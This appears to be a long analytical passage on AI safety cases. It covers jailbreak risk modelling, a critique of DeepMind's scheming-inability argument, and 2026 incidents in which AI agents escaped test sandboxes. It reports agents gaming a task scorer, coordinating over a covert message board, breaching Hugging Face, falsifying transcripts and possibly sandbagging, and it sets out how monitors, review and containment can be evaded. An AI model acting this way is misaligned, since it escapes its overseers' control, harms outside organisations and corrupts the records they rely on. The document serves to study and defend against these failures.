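It is too lenient if risk rises steeply and then levels off, or if the newcomers have already made progress without the assistant. Neither refinement justifies the original two months unless new attempts are very slow. The published simulation can't resolve this because it draws starting dates evenly across the whole run, so even a widely publicized jailbreak would not change how many simulated people start an attempt the next day.

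### Whether publicity brings more attempts

The safety case itself contains a reason to expect more attempts. Its attackers respond to how much effort an attack takes, and safeguards reduce risk by making some of them run out of patience. Anyone who gives up within two weeks isn't counted as having made an attempt. If a jailbreak removes most of the frustration, some of those people may carry on past two weeks, which would raise the number of attempts even if nobody new takes an interest. This is Lucas's objection from economics, since the old rate partly reflects how discouraging the old safeguards were.

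*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack as the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. It allows all four to change as AI systems improve. The product of the first two corresponds to *a* in the uplift model, so *a* would triple if the number of attackers doubled and each made 50% more attempts.

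Across the nine scenarios, all four factors contributed to the estimated rise in risk, and none dominated. When nine cybersecurity experts assessed a ransomware attack on a small company, they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this may simply be because a probability can't exceed one, whereas the number of attackers has no upper limit. Language models simulating experts gave probabilities within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower.

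Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their work is also only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because they link the number of attackers to what an AI system can do and assume throughout that attackers have full access to it. They don't estimate how many people would start attacking if access suddenly became easy.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the safety case by one of the organisations behind it, predicts that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will grow during deployment. This growth could leave the fixed rate unchanged, because many of the people who look for jailbreaks are curious or want a reward, and have no plan to hurt anyone. Their numbers could grow tenfold while a stayed at 20. The safety case already allows for these people as a source of jailbreaks that attackers might later use.

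Anthropic has published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which gives a technique the full score for "discoverability" if it is already public. The company evidently thinks that publicity makes a jailbreak more dangerous. The simulation already includes the danger from wider access, because every attacker gets the jailbreak on the day it appears, but whether publicity also attracts more attackers is a separate question.

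It is reasonable to think that the availability of jailbreaks attracts few new attackers. Few people want to cause a catastrophe and will work on it for months, and a shortage of jailbreaks may not be what stops the others. Clymer and colleagues support their assumption with expert assessment, not data. The developer therefore has grounds to expect some increase in attackers but no good estimate of its size, and the simulation assumes no increase.

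### The authors' replies

Clymer and colleagues have three answers to such worries. The developer can make the assumptions conservative, keeps evaluating the safeguards after launch, and can restrict access if the other measures fail.

Conservatism works if the developer applies it to the right quantity. Experts who think there are 20 attempts a year could enter 60 and be confident that the true number was lower. If a jailbreak then tripled the real rate, the estimate would still hold. But in the example, 60 attempts give an uplift of $360 million, which is above the $200 million threshold, so the developer couldn't launch. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

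Continuous evaluation helps the developer notice new jailbreaks sooner. A red team that follows public discussion of jailbreaks should learn of a new one about as soon as attackers do, and the risk estimate rises when the red team succeeds with it. However, the developer still calculates that estimate with the old value of a. Even though the red team would correctly report that evasion had become easy, the uplift model would still predict three months until the threshold.

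The developer's logs could help to correct this, since they record every request the classifiers block. A surge in blocked requests after a jailbreak appeared would suggest that more people were attempting misuse. But requests that used the jailbreak to get past the classifiers would not be in this record, so the number of blocked requests could fall while the danger increased.

Restricting access is the strongest of the three because it works however many attackers there are. A recent case shows how quickly a company can do it. Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. The company couldn't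 check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Decoder also noted that the new classifier rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June and access returned the next day. Less than three weeks passed between the order and the return of access, which would fit within the month in the safety case.

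The episode is weaker evidence about how long a company takes to decide, because the government made the decision and Anthropic objected to it. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It may well have been right about this jailbreak, and nobody had found a universal one. But a developer who faces an ambiguous report, angry customers and a risk estimate still below the threshold has strong reasons to wait for more evidence. If the uplift model held the attempt rate fixed, that developer would conclude from it that there was time to wait.

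Anthropic has since promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock and to take immediate preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks. Its example of a jailbreak that severe is one that somebody is already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. A developer who relied on the three-month simulation would have to act well before that point.

### A limit the developer could state

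Under the five tests, a safety case should not simply hold the attempt rate fixed. The developer can't control the rate, a jailbreak may change it, and it could change within days. The remaining option is to state a range and monitor the rate.

The toy calculation suggests how. If noticing takes n months and responding takes one, the developer acts in time as long as

m ≤ 3 / (1 + n)

If the developer takes two weeks to notice, the case holds as long as attempts no more than double. If it takes one week, the limit is about 2.4 times as many attempts. The developer could then replace "the released jailbreak does not change the rate" with "the rate does not more than double in the six weeks after a jailbreak becomes public". The new statement may also be false, but experts can argue about a number, and the developer can see how much a faster response would raise the limit. If noticing still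 took two weeks but the response took only two more, the limit would rise from double the original rate to triple.

A stricter developer could restrict access as soon as someone publishes a universal jailbreak, without waiting for the risk estimate to rise. The safety case would then depend much less on the value of a. But the developer would sometimes shut out every customer over a jailbreak that no attacker would have used.

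### Harm that takes days

All of these calculations assume that attempts are slow. Clymer and colleagues say that a one-month response is too long if a universal jailbreak would let somebody cause large-scale harm within a few days. They also expect their kind of safety case to be hard to justify where a few requests are enough to cause such harm, and they leave fast threats as an open question.

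A better estimate of the number of attackers would not close this gap. If an attack takes five days, a single attacker who starts on the day of the collapse can finish more than three weeks before the month is up. The developer would need to respond within hours or argue that no universal jailbreak will appear during the validity period. AISI has found one in every system it tested, which makes that argument very hard to support, and Anthropic itself thinks people will probably find them eventually.

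## The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme harmfully

The developer in the misuse example could not use an inability argument, because its assistant would have given attackers real help. In 2025, Google DeepMind used one to address scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The company argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. It therefore did not have to prove that the model's goals were harmless, which would be harder.

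The conclusion holds only if people oversee the model well enough and its abilities don't grow too much before somebody tests it again. The company's tests didn't measure either condition. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett, who led that review, then worked with another team that tried to reuse the argument in a fictional robot company.

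### Two abilities that a schemer would need

Google DeepMind set out its case in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. Stealth, in this context, is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about one's own deployment and make use of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
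2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has each ability despite its test results. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is only 1 per cent. But if the company is 90 per cent sure of premise 1, it can't be much more than 89 per cent confident in the whole argument. Nearly all the doubt then comes from premise 1, which no test of the model can settle.

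The company cites expert consensus for the situational-awareness half of premise 1. The reviewers found support in the cited works for the weaker view that situational awareness matters to safety and comes in degrees. They found no good reason to think that danger starts at the "basic" level. One of the cited papers describes ways an AI system can go wrong without any situational awareness.

The company bases its stealth argument on an analogy with human employees. It says that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If overseers watch an AI at least as closely as they watch staff, and the AI resembles a person in relevant ways, it would also need exceptional stealth to do either. The company's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this step, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that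 draws the analogy.

### Sixteen tests

The evidence for premise 2 comes from eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. Researchers gave the model computer tasks and recorded whether it used facts about its own set-up or avoided detection. They compared its stealth performance with that of humans. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, reports no success in 50 trials on eight of the situational-awareness tests and low success on three of the stealth tests. Google concluded that the risk of severe harm was low because the models had limited situational awareness.

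Fifty failures in a row are fairly good evidence about a single task. If the model's true success rate were 6 per cent, it would fail all fifty trials less than one time in twenty. But a model with a success rate of 1 per cent would fail all fifty about 60 per cent of the time. An agent that hundreds of engineers use every day gets many attempts, and at that rate it would succeed about ten times in every thousand.

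Adding more tests helps only if they measure different things. According to the reviewers, nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests are variations on one problem, in which the model must notice a restriction in its own set-up, so they count only about three distinct tests. They thought two of the stealth tests were informative and two others were weak evidence against the company's claim. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected. The human scores used for comparison were noisy and came from very few people.

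A failed test is also ambiguous. The model may lack situational awareness, it may have it but use the tools badly, or it may have sandbagged, meaning it underperformed on purpose. Sandbagging is especially awkward because it requires some of the situational awareness that the test is supposed to detect. Google DeepMind acknowledged the problem.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably do what these tests require, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

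### Which system, and deployed where?

Six people carried out the review, each spending about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, a common way in safety engineering to counter developers' bias towards their own case. Several of their main findings concern operating conditions that the company never specified.

The reviewers could not tell whether the case was about the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and surrounding software. They wrote their own description of a realistic deployment, with eleven components ranging from the person who assigns a task to the emergency response. The company's tests covered only one of these, the language model. The other ten matter because they can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that cannot work out where it is running may find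 the answer in its instructions or in notes from an earlier session.

The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees, and billions of people use Android and Chrome. A coding agent that only a research team can use carries much less risk than one that can change Chrome. A company can restrict an agent to certain teams, but the restriction supports the safety claim only if the case specifies which teams.

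The paper also gives no number for "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

The reviewers held the paper to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. This may be unfair to the company. Its safety framework of September 2025 describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory, and the paper may have been a piece of research. The reviewers also praised the paper as unusually open about its structure and weak points, and they could review it only because the company had published it.

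Phuong clarified the main claim before the review began, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. The published version contains no response from the company. The original paper anticipates some of the criticism, acknowledging that an AI might act faster than its overseers, that people might trust it more than they trust staff, and that economic pressure might weaken oversight. Google DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk from these problems or explain why that risk was acceptable.

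### Two expensive accidents

The reviewers challenge the premise about ordinary oversight with two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change could do great damage without any stealth, and the company's ordinary controls failed to stop it.

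The company's diagram claims that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The CrowdStrike outage refutes that claim as worded. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion standard for severe harm, so it doesn't refute the claim, at least by that standard. It is better evidence of how little time overseers may have.

Both were accidents, while Google DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate harm. Google DeepMind could point to this difference in reply, but reviewers who miss a dangerous mistake by an honest colleague may well miss the same mistake when somebody makes it on purpose. The saboteur would only have to pass for a careless programmer, which takes far less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

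The saboteur would also have to know which mistake to make and have the access to make it. Companies make enormous numbers of software changes, and very few cause harm like CrowdStrike's did, so the examples show that one change can cause severe harm but not that such a change is easy to find. Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had the access to make one depends on what "internal deployment" means. If the company kept the model away from every system where one change could cause severe harm, the conclusion might still hold, but the argument would then depend on restricted access and much less on the model's lack of stealth.

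### How long a test result lasts

Google's safety framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. According to the reviewers, the company assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models built before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. The safety case mentions "immediate successors" within four months, but gives no measurable condition under which it would stop being valid. The reviewers wanted it to state how long it remains valid and justify that period.

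The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level leaves room for capabilities to grow. Suppose the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every four months, roughly the pace in recent estimates. After t months, task length has grown by a factor of 2^(t/4). The table compares this with slower growth, with a doubling every seven months. The last column shows how low the alert threshold would have to be if the critical level were an eight-hour task.

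| Months since the test | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Highest safe alert threshold (4-month doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 times | 1.10 times | 6.7 hours |
| 4 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 4 hours |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 hours |
| 12 | 8 times | 3.3 times | 1 hour |

An alert threshold at half the critical level therefore leaves four months before abilities reach the critical level. The margin also has to cover the time needed to introduce safeguards. If the company tests every four months and then needs three months to introduce safeguards, abilities could grow by a factor of 3.4 before the safeguards are working, so the alert threshold would have to be at about 30 per cent of the critical level.

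Task length is only a proxy, because it doesn't measure stealth directly. A model could improve at long programming jobs without getting better at avoiding detection. It could also gain situational awareness from a new memory feature while its task length stayed the same. Even scores on two programming benchmarks can improve at different rates. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google's Pro models improved fivefold on one coding benchmark in a year and twofold on another. If a model has scored zero in fifty trials, there is no trend to extrapolate, so the first measured improvement may be a large jump.

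There is still good reason to expect the relevant abilities to grow, because an agent that understands its surroundings and can plan around obstacles is more useful to customers. The reviewers point out that the company is working to build such agents. The developer is therefore changing this operating condition deliberately, whereas most operating conditions change against a developer's wishes or without its attention.

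Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes a successor, released in February, as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Google DeepMind had also issued two new versions of its safety framework before the review appeared in April 2026, the second ten days before the date on the review. Even if the original case was sound, its four months had ended long before the review.

### A robot company inherits the argument

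In the trial by Barrett and colleagues, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The researchers first looked at whether RobotCorp could use Google DeepMind's argument as a ready-made component, as a carmaker uses the safety documents supplied with a bought-in part.

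The argument didn't fit RobotCorp's situation because it concerned severe harm inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which RobotCorp would not be buying. RobotCorp also had a stricter limit on harm. It would not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' figure. Barrett and colleagues say that the inability argument was arguably a control argument, which relies on people and safeguards around the model to prevent harm.

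They would welcome a true inability argument, which would hold for any customer. But they doubt that such an argument will remain possible for the most capable models, given the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in their 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

The team replaced the inherited assumption about oversight, which no test could contradict, with a target for the share of planted harmful changes that the checks must catch. The new checks don't rely on reviewers being cleverer than the agent. Every change goes through them, the checking tools run where the agent cannot alter them, and the company analyses the agent's changes both individually and together.

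The team left the target blank, but a rough calculation shows how demanding it might be. The case allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of unacceptable harm from scheming through product code over three months. Suppose that the agent certainly tries to cause harm, and that the robots' physical limits fail to contain a harmful change one time in 100. The checks can then miss at most 1 harmful change in 400 if the agent tries once, or about 1 in 20,000 if it tries fifty times.

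RobotCorp would have to plant about 1,200 harmful changes, and catch all of them, to demonstrate the easier figure with 95 per cent confidence. For the harder figure, it would have to plant and catch about 60,000. The number of attempts therefore matters as much here as it did for human attackers, and the safety case has to include an upper limit on it.

### Three problems of timing

RobotCorp's claim lasts three months. Barrett and colleagues record three objections about time, and their answers are not equally strong.

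A response may come too late if harmful code has already gone into a product. Monitoring at AI companies often lags behind the work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. That may be too slow, since the whole Knight Capital disaster took 45 minutes. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

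RobotCorp mostly avoids this race by holding code back until it has passed the checks. But some harmful patterns only become visible after several changes have entered the codebase, in which case the company would suspend the agent and remove everything it had contributed since the last verified version. Harmful code could still sit in the product build until then, and the team lists this as a remaining weakness.

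The agent's abilities may also grow during the three months. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of the tasks it can complete would increase by a factor of 1.7. The team relies on its rule that an updated agent can only propose code until the company has repeated the tests. This rule handles upgrades well because it works no matter when they arrive.

It works less well for growth that comes without a new version. RobotCorp's engineers will get better at instructing the agent, and the codebase it reads will contain more of its own work. The team partly allows for this by assuming an expert adversary who knows the whole codebase. But if RobotCorp's own staff write the planted changes, the test can't show how well the checks would work against an agent much more skilled than any of them.

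The hardest problem is code in robots that customers already own. The agent may write that code in three months, but the code can cause harm for as long as the robots work. Suspending the agent does not help. The team counts harmful code as residual risk if it gets past the checks, an audit of the shipped software, and the robots' physical limits.

The risk also builds up with each renewal. The limit for the whole case, including mistakes and misuse, is a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm in each three-month period. If RobotCorp renewed the case for ten years with the risk at that same limit each time, the total would be about 1 in 250.

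### How the review of AI-written code wears down

RobotCorp is imaginary, so no real staff have had to work with its checks under time pressure. Staff at a real company would adjust the checks to get their work done. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) looked for such adjustments in a generic AI company whose engineers use coding agents. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI safety organisation.

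The pattern they describe resembles Rasmussen's drift towards the safety boundary. Engineers ask for exceptions to the agents' permissions, and the exceptions accumulate. Somebody deletes monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. The review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but the same pressures drive them all and each one reduces the margin of safety, so controls that should back one another up weaken together.

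Deleting a rule can be harmful even if the rule has not been triggered for a year. A rule that guards against something that happens once in five years on average has an 82 per cent chance of going a whole year without being triggered. Review can also become less thorough even though nobody changes a rule. A reviewer with 20 hours a week can spend 20 minutes on each of 60 changes. If the agent raises the number to 240, the reviewer has only five minutes for each, and the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews every change.

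Google DeepMind's first premise requires people to watch an AI at least as closely as they watch employees. But as an agent improves, it produces more code and earns more trust, and people tend to review each change less closely as a result. The strength of oversight therefore fails the independence test, so the safety case would have to model it or set a lower bound that the company could check.

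Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, which describe how companies are supposed to operate, and have not confirmed that the drift happens anywhere. Two of them also worked on the external review of Google DeepMind's case, so that review and this paper are not independent criticisms. Their method assumes everyone is doing their best, but an agent that deliberately exploited the drift could make matters worse.

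They also describe a problem that extra time would not solve. A coding agent submits its work with an explanation of what the code does, and reviewers who read the explanation first tend to check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues say this affects even careful reviewers, but offer no measurements.

As a countermeasure, RobotCorp's case has two people review each safety-relevant change. Neither is the engineer who instructed the agent, and neither sees the agent's explanation on the first pass. Barrett and colleagues note that the agent's description of a change could still steer the reviewers' attention. To test this countermeasure, they propose a trial in which one group of reviewers sees the explanations and another does not. The trial would measure how many faults each group catches and whether reviewers catch fewer as they work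 through more changes. A real company could run it now with its own engineers and backlog.

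## Test environments assumed to be sealed off

A code reviewer's attention is hard to hold fixed, as was the attention of Uber's operator in Tempe. A sealed test environment seems much easier to hold fixed, because the developer builds it, decides what it connects to and can switch it off. AI companies test new models in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. As long as the sandbox stays sealed, nothing the model does can harm anyone outside, so the developer can run a dangerous test without first showing that the model is weak or well-behaved.

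Under the control test, a safety case may treat a condition enforced by the developer as fixed only if the system cannot reach the means of enforcement. A sandbox is software, and the latest models are very good at breaking software. The problem is worst in cybersecurity tests, which measure this skill. Before running such a test, the developer doesn't know how good the model is, so they don't know whether the sandbox will contain it. A higher score weakens the grounds for having assumed that it would.

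### What OpenAI took for granted

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was assumed to be sealed off and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran the models without the filters its products use to block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Safety therefore depended mainly on isolating the test environment.

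The agents had no direct internet access but needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them a package store on its own network that fetched the software for them. Many agents used the same login for the store. The agents were therefore "isolated" only if the store did nothing but fetch software and the agents sharing it had no contact with one another. Both conditions had failed by the end of May.

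| Date in 2026 | Agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One agent, whose task needs files it cannot reach, tries to get out through the store and fails; others start leaving notes for each other there | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the store | |
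| 27 June | | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the store | Responders find the break-in, take the store offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach a public website and start a new message board | |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins in public data and shares them | |
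| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces a break-in; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's research systems | A security alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and stops the tests |

Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face determined that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

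According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. On 20 July, 12 days after that first contact and a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI took almost four times as long to notice as the agents took to first extract data, so its response was far too slow to prevent the theft. The alarm came from the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack.

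### Warnings and repairs

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June, responders already knew that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviours require escalation and who may stop a run, which suggests that on-call staff in June had to rely only on their own judgement.

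The repairs in early July closed the routes that agents had used, but agents got out again within two days of the rebuild. One reason is that the model had changed too. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack, and OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the leaks were open. Part of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for results. An agent that solved a task by going out of bounds sometimes earned the reward anyway, which made it more likely to do so again. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on.

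This is feedback in the sense used for the parcel thieves, because gaps in the environment changed the model in ways that made it better at finding gaps. A safety case that treated each repair as restoring the original condition would have missed the change in the model.

The tasks themselves added to the pressure. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These make up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Whether every task has a solution affects the quality of the benchmark, and because these agents rarely gave up, it also affected how hard they pushed against the sandbox.

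OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that took a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It describes the causes accurately, but it is doubtful that the combination is rare, because the causes were linked. Impossible tasks sent persistent agents looking for help, and the messages then drew in other agents. Agents had also escaped in May and taken over the store in June.

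### Agents that were meant to work alone

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, each in its own sandbox. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records of their reasoning.

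The agents soon divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients of assignments often passed parts of them on. Some agents joined experiments that might ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the result. The group reached milestones that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone.

They were trying to fool the program that scored the tasks, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Within hours of starting the board, they had found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the program would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check. A developer listing hazards in advance would be very unlikely to anticipate an attack on another company aimed at getting past a check that didn't exist.

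Communication also undermines a common way of estimating risk, which is to test agents one at a time and multiply by the number in use. Suppose that getting out of a sandbox takes three discoveries, and that each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making each of them. An agent on its own needs all three, so its chance is 1 in a million. For n agents working separately, the chance that at least one gets out is about n in a million. If they share what they find, each discovery only has to occur to somebody, and the chance becomes

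(1 − 0.99ⁿ)³

| Number of agents | Chance of an escape if they work separately | Chance of an escape if they share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.99% |

A developer who tested 10,000 agents one at a time would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no escape. The test would be sound, but its result would be nearly useless for predicting what 1,000 communicating agents would do, because it measures only the product of the three chances, and the group's risk depends on each of them separately. An escape also does more damage when agents communicate, because the agent that gets out can show the others how.

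These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every agent learns of every discovery and that the discoveries can come in any order. Real agents duplicated one another's work. Contact could in principle also lower the risk, because an agent that saw the others going too far could tell them to stop. But METR describes agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

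OpenAI's most reassuring result came from early experiments after the incident, in which the instructions and surrounding software from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. If the lone agent in the example became 100 times less likely to escape, its chance would fall to 1 in 100 million. But if that reduction came equally from each of the three discoveries, 1,000 agents that shared what they found would still have a 69 per cent chance of escaping.

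METR's account has limits. Its team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions went unmentioned. METR also acknowledges that it wanted companies to remain willing to invite outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls when drafting. These limits cast little doubt on the basic finding, because the message board itself survived as evidence.

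A developer can respond by enforcing separation or by testing agents in groups, and OpenAI now does some of both. It restricts communication to authorised agents and has added checks for attempts to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists a test of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The company's September framework also makes unapproved coordination a reportable incident, even if it does no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

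### Tests that were never sealed

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The cause was simpler than in OpenAI's case, where agents had to defeat a barrier, because Anthropic's tests were open to the outside world from the start.

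Modelling how isolation might fail would have been little use to Anthropic, because the sandbox was not isolated to begin with. The company needed to verify the isolation. Before a test begins, somebody can try to reach the outside from inside the sandbox and refuse to start the test if the attempt succeeds. Suppose that 1 set-up in 200 is misconfigured and that this check catches 95 per cent of them. Then only 1 test in 4,000 runs unsealed, and calculating that rate requires no estimates about the AI model.

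The check has to be repeated because engineers keep changing the systems around a sandbox. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes, each harmless on its own, can together open a gap. A check also covers only the routes the checker thought to try. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI found a misconfigured network setting and used it to reach the internet. As at Anthropic, the setting was already wrong, but only a capable model found it. A good enough check therefore has to search for gaps about as well as the system under test, so verifying the sandbox also involves modelling what that system could find.

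### Stopping by default

OpenAI changed its alert rules in August. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. If the alert points to a serious security violation and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The new rule would have required the on-call staff on 27 June to justify continuing the run rather than stopping it. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

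On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that cover training. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers construct their safety arguments only once a model is finished. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' three parts as training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them. Several of the proposals match conditions that had failed in July. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up faulty training tasks, penalise models that exploit the test environment, use monitors that can pause a run automatically, and keep records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

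The proposal about records matters because every monitor depends on them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. Even if that is right, a safety case shouldn't assume that the logs are accurate when agents have already tried to falsify them.

The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company or after release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

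### Testing the barrier with the strongest models

OpenAI also no longer treats containment as something to establish once. After the September escape, it paused training of its most advanced models and had teams of agents, running on its models that were best at cyberattacks, look for ways out. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors, but they did find previously unknown flaws, ways out of individual sandboxes and covert ways to communicate. OpenAI fixed what it could, resumed training on 1 October and made such testing part of the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed.

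The claim about hidden routes is about containment and monitoring together. OpenAI had kept some connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that its agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. But the result would have been much less reassuring if the monitors had been off, as they were in July.

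Under the five tests, the strongest available attacker gives a conservative bound. If it can't get out, a weaker model probably can't either. But its failure is little evidence about a stronger model, and developers train new models expecting them to be stronger. OpenAI acknowledges that future models may find unknown weaknesses and that complete isolation isn't currently feasible, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The bound also holds only if the attacking model does its best. If the model held back on purpose, which was a concern in the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the barrier would look stronger than it is.

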